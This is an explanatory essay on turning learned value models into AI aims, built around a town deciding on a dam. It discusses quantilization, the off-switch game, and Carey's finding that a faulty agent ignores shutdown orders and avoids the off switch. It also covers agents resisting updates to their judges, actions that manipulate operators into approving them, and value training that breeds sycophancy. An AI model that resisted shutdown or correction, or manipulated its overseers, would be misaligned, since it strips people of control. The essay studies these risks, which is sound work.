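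Simulated outcomes, which helped the customer buying a television, also help people who can't follow the technical details of a decision. A resident who can't follow an engineer's report on groundwater can understand a simulation in which her well runs dry. This turns a technical question into one she can answer, provided the world model correctly predicts what will happen to the well.

This works only for consequences that people can recognise. The people checking summaries in the experiment by Saunders and others had the text and unlimited time, and still missed most of the serious errors. If a plan slowly weakened the dam's foundations, or moved decisions about the river from the council to a company through a series of reasonable-looking contracts, residents could watch every year of the simulation without noticing anything wrong. More detail might make matters worse by giving residents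 more to check in the same afternoon.

Wen and colleagues could count their evaluators' mistakes because every question had a known answer. Designers could do something similar by showing residents simulations of real dams with faults that engineers later discovered, and counting how many residents notice them. If few do, the town would have reason not to rely on residents' approval of a new dam. Even if many do, the test would only show that residents can recognise faults engineers already understand, and a powerful planner may find a plan whose faults no engineer has seen before.

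## Turning a learned value model into an aim to act on

A value model scores each plan but doesn't determine how the scores are used, so even one that predicted every resident's verdict perfectly would not be an aim. The town's adviser could recommend the plan with the highest score. A power company could use the same scores to work out which families would object most strongly to the dam, and announce it while those families were away.

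Designers therefore need a rule for using the scores to choose the system's actions. Researchers have proposed several, which differ in how much they depend on the scores being right.

### Taking the highest score

The simplest rule is to take the action with the highest predicted score. Gao and colleagues found that optimizing ever harder for a learned score eventually does harm. A small calculation shows why the harm is likely to come from plans unlike any that people have judged.

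In a simple example, a system compares 1,000 ordinary plans for the river with 1,000 very strange ones. Each ordinary plan has a true value of 0. Each strange one has a true value of −3, because people have spent centuries arranging the town to suit themselves, so most drastic changes would make it worse. The value model was trained on ordinary plans, so its errors on them are small, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its errors on strange plans have a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will be about 1.6 among the ordinary plans and about 3.5 among the strange ones, so the system will choose a strange plan and leave the town worse off by 3.

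The system could penalise uncertainty by subtracting three standard deviations from each plan's score, which would leave the best ordinary plan at about 0.1 and the best strange one at −2.5. But this requires knowing that the errors on strange plans are four times as large as those on ordinary plans, and the system has no verdicts on strange plans from which to estimate this.

### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

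Another approach is to search less hard for the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a probability distribution D over actions, for example how likely people ordinarily are to take each one. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its probability under D.

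This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses action a, and c(a) the harm in that action that the score leaves out. If c is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ_a Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_a D(a) · c(a)

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary action. For example, engineers might produce 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which has a hidden flaw that causes 500 units of harm. In the worst case, the flaw also gives that plan the highest score.

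| How the system chooses | Chance of the flawed plan | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary plan at random | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 5 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 50 |
| Highest score | Certain | 500 |

Taking the best-scoring of ten random ordinary plans has the same limit, because it can make a plan at most ten times as likely as picking one at random would. Both methods also miss any brilliant plan that no engineer would ordinarily draw up.

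One objection to systems that aim only to do well enough is that they might build a maximiser to do the job for them. A quantilizer would rarely do this, as long as people rarely build maximisers themselves.

The guarantee is only as good as the ordinary actions in D. A town's archive of past decisions would be a natural source for D, but if councils ordinarily cleared villages without paying the tenants, a quantilizer might do the same. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer can also make a catastrophe up to ten times as likely, which may be too much even if the original risk is small. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when they act repeatedly. If a disaster takes three unusual choices in a row, the same quantilizer can make it up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely.

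Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the bound also needs a limit on how good an action's unscored effects can be, because large benefits can cancel out large harms in an average. If half of all ordinary dams bring an unscored benefit of 1,000 and half an unscored harm of 1,000, the average is 0. If the harmful dams score higher, the top tenth contains only harmful ones, and the town can expect to lose 1,000. Carey proves that when the unscored effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of ordinary conduct has a guarantee.

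Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which maximising the given score leads to odd behaviour. In one, the score measured how far a hopping robot leaned forward, and the maximiser made the robot lean until it fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from human demonstrations, beat the maximiser on the true objective in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the robot task, and did somewhat worse on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task with a theoretical guarantee.

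### Staying uncertain and asking

Designers can also leave the system unsure of what people want, so that it has a reason to ask. In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's utility function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine learns about it from what the person does.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when such a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide. Switching off is worth 0. The action is worth U to the person, and the machine doesn't know U. A person who always decides correctly allows the action only when U is positive, so

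value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the machine's beliefs. The right-hand side is the best the machine can do without asking. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative.

In the dam example, the adviser might believe the dam is worth either 10 or −10 to the town. The last column covers a council that makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

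| Adviser's confidence that the dam is good | Build without asking | Ask a council that never errs | Ask a council that errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

With these payoffs, the adviser stops asking once its confidence exceeds the council's 95% reliability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and they find the same kind of trade-off. A machine that is certain what someone wants will defer only if that person never errs.

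This is sometimes the right behaviour. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. Defenders of assistance games can add that a machine does people no harm by ignoring their mistakes if it has correctly learned what they want, but people most need an off switch when the machine is confident and wrong.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies that case. In one of its games, a system can take a bold action, worth 2 or −50 to the person with equal probability, or a cautious one worth 1. One system in ten has a sign error that makes the bold action appear to be worth 2 or 54. Both numbers are greater than 1, so the faulty system takes the bold action whatever it learns about the person. It also ignores an order to shut down, because the order is only evidence about which of the two numbers is right, and continuing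 appears better either way. The person loses 50 in 5% of all games, which outweighs everything they can gain in the others.

Carey notes that mistaken starting beliefs can have the same effect as a programming error. If the town's archive contains no verdicts from tenants, the adviser may not consider any utility function in which tenants' losses count heavily. No protest by tenants could then correct this, because the adviser is uncertain only about which of the utility functions its designers included is right.

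Carey also tried making the system shut down on command regardless of what it calculates. This made the game worth playing again, with an expected value of 0.9. But the faulty system avoided the point at which the person gives the command whenever it could. A large reward for shutting down made even the correct system shut down, so it did no useful work. Rewarding shutdown with exactly what the system would have earned by continuing was fragile, because the system would avoid the switch for the slightest gain, such as reusing the switch's parts.

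*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that no single reward, maximised in the usual way, can meet all five criteria for corrigibility that Soares and others set out in 2015. The proof covers a class of problems where the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its rewards. The paper proposes several separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after it has met the safety requirements. A learned value model could supply the reward for the task, but people would still have to write the higher-priority safety requirements themselves, which value learning was meant to avoid.

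### Choosing what people would approve of

Paul Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents* proposes having people rate actions instead of outcomes. In his example, an agent called Arthur predicts how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if others are better. Arthur's decisions are therefore limited by whichever of the two is less able.

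Christiano accepts this limit because he expects such an agent to fail less badly. If Hugh were apathetic and rated everything carelessly, Arthur would do careless work, and someone would soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users and hide it. Hugh doesn't have to give most of the ratings himself, so they can be the ratings he would give if he had more time, assistants and powerful computers. As Arthur improves, he can help design a better overseer.

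The result depends on how Hugh rates actions. Christiano describes a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur expects 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for staying off, so he drives. Hugh could avoid this by judging the decision on what Arthur knew, or by making the penalty for excessive caution very small. If Hugh rated staying off a safe bridge 0.995, Arthur would expect slightly more for staying off than for crossing. The historians of the twenty towns made the same mistake as Hugh does when he rates only with ones and zeros, so a system that learned approval from their verdicts would accept too much risk.

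Arthur still searches for the action with the highest predicted rating, so he might find one that Hugh approves of only because Hugh misunderstands it. Christiano proposes applying the same rule to Arthur's reasoning. Arthur would take each step because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for his own blind spots. This could help if the steps are simple enough for Hugh to judge. Otherwise Hugh would make errors in rating the steps instead of the actions, since he would have to rate millions of small steps correctly.

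Christiano's main doubt is whether anyone can build a capable agent of this kind without it developing its own goals. He is also least comfortable with the version that learns approval from labelled examples, which is the version we would need for learning from a record of past verdicts.

### Actions that cause their own approval

A proposal posted on an online forum in 2026 removes the reward altogether. Its "reward-free agent" is a model trained only to answer questions accurately. Someone describes the situation, asks for the best action, and carries out the answer. Since the model learned from human answers, it should return the action that people will consider best in hindsight. The author argues that ordinary training for prediction is unlikely to create goals by accident, because it adjusts the model to fit the data and cannot change the world to fit the model. A pure predictor would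 therefore have no reason to tamper with its sensors, whereas an agent trained by reward might.

One concern is that an action could cause its own approval. If a bad action led to the operator being manipulated into believing it was right, the prediction that people would call it best would come true.

This can happen without any manipulation. If the town builds the dam, the valley families leave, and the people who remain work at the power station and live beside the lake. If it builds levees, the farms stay and nobody misses the lake. In either case, 80% of the later residents might endorse what the town did. The question of what people will judge best would then have two correct answers, and the town couldn't decide between them by predicting those judgements accurately.

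The author suggests a test to find out whether a model chooses answers for their effects. The tester asks whether the next card on the table will be a heart. If the model answers yes, the tester will put down the queen of hearts. If it answers no, he will put down a random card. The author expects a model with goals to answer yes, which is certain to be right, and a pure predictor to answer no, because most cards aren't hearts. But the correct prediction depends on what the model expects itself to say. If it gives a probability of p to answering yes, the probability of a heart is

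p + (1 − p) / 4

This exceeds a half whenever p exceeds a third, so a pure predictor could also answer yes. The author concedes that a predictor with no view about its own answer may behave as if it had goals.

As a remedy, the author would train the model on examples of such situations, with the honest choice marked as best. One example is a game the player could win by exploiting a bug. A jury of earlier versions of the model, along with a person, would have to agree almost unanimously before a new example entered the training data. The post reports no experiments, and the author admits that the examples may not cover enough kinds of situation.

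### A fixed aim or a changing one

Hibbard's design avoids the problem of the two correct answers by having present-day people rate both futures before either exists. But he left open how people would rate futures in which their values had changed. In his book, the agent updates its judges from time to time. This reduces the risk of value lock-in that comes with a fixed aim, but it gives power to anyone who can shape opinion, including the system itself.

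As Soares warned, an agent may also have a reason to prevent such an update. Suppose today's residents rate the levees 0.7 and the dam 0.1, and the agent predicts that residents in twenty years will prefer the dam. By today's ratings, keeping today's residents as judges scores 0.7 because it leads to the levees, while replacing them scores 0.1 because it leads to the dam. The agent will allow the update only if today's residents care enough about their successors having a say.

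An agent in an assistance game doesn't have this reason, as long as it treats later judgements as better evidence about something that stays the same, like the contents of Bostrom's envelope. This works for a resident who changes her mind about the dam after learning that the reservoir will fill with silt. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people's preferences also drift, or change because people deliberately take up a new way of life or adapt to oppression by wanting less. In these cases the later preference isn't better informed than the earlier one, so an agent can't treat it as a correction. Averaging over a person's past, present and future selves would require someone to decide how much each self counts.

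Christiano leaves these decisions to the overseer. Arthur can change his own method, or even his overseer, if Hugh approves, which avoids committing early to a mistake. But a manipulator has to persuade Hugh only once, because once Hugh hands over his role, the new overseer controls every later rating, including the rating of any proposal to bring Hugh back. The town would face the same danger if the council let the power company take over the adviser for a year and the company could extend the arrangement.

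### A role in place of a single aim

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to build a general aim out of preferences at all, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Two residents may both prefer levees, one because she thinks graves are sacred and the other because levees cost less. A value model trained on their choices records the same preference for both, so the record doesn't show which one would change her mind if the price of levees doubled.

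Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that preferences are usually specific to a context. The contractors who rated chatbot answers judged how well an answer followed an instruction, not whether it was good for the user's life or for the world. They accept learned rewards for limited tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against price, but they reject extending this approach to a score that covers everything.

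They would have the people each AI system affects negotiate standards that suit its role, and have the system follow those standards rather than pursue humanity's combined preferences. The dam adviser might have to set out every serious option, state how uncertain its forecasts are, say who would lose their home, and leave the decision to the council. It could do this without knowing whether the dam is better than the levees.

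A defender of preferences could reply that the system should satisfy people's informed preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial answer, but it doesn't cover changes that aren't learning. The defender could also say that negotiated standards bring back the problem of combining judgements, since the power company and the tenants may disagree as sharply about what a good adviser does as they do about the dam. Still, they may find it easier to agree that an adviser shouldn't hide an option than to agree on which option is best. Standards for a role give less guidance in the situations a general aim is meant for, where the system has to act on something nobody foresaw and has no council to consult.

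The criticism also applies less directly to recorded moral judgements than to consumer preferences. A landowner can condemn an eviction that would make her richer, so her judgement expresses something other than what she wants for herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do consider training systems on moral judgements, but they doubt that imitating them produces reliable reasoning about questions far from past experience. They want formal theories of moral reasoning that could be used to check the results.

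### What training on one value does to the others

All these proposals describe how a system should choose. A developer who starts from a language model also has to make it choose that way, usually by training it on examples. This training may change more than the developer intended.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured these side effects. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, and trained four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. They used both DPO and direct training on examples of good answers. They then tested each trained model on the other values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a is the model's average score for following some value before training and a′ its score afterwards, the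 effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives 0.5, because training has closed half of the gap to 1. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

The similarity between two values' descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how much the values rose and fell together, so developers could not foresee side effects by reading the descriptions. Comparing patterns of activity inside the model as it applied each value worked much better, with a correlation of 0.45, though the highest possible for a measure of this kind was about 0.89. A language model scored the answers and the models were fairly small, but the experiment is still good evidence that developers can't tell from a written list of values what a model trained on it will do.

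Liu and colleagues also trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted a message that went against those values into each conversation. Models held to their values better when the six had similar internal patterns (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions made no clear difference. A general aim would have to combine values much less alike, such as mercy towards tenants and strict accuracy about flood risk.

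Even good values can have unwanted effects. Liu and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less accurate, and another study in which various beneficial values made models more inclined to validate the user. The side effects aren't always bad, as other researchers found that training on certain positive traits improved behaviour broadly. A town that trained its adviser to be compassionate towards displaced families might get one that also told the council whatever it wanted to hear. The town couldn't predict this from the description of compassion, so it would have to test the adviser's honesty separately.
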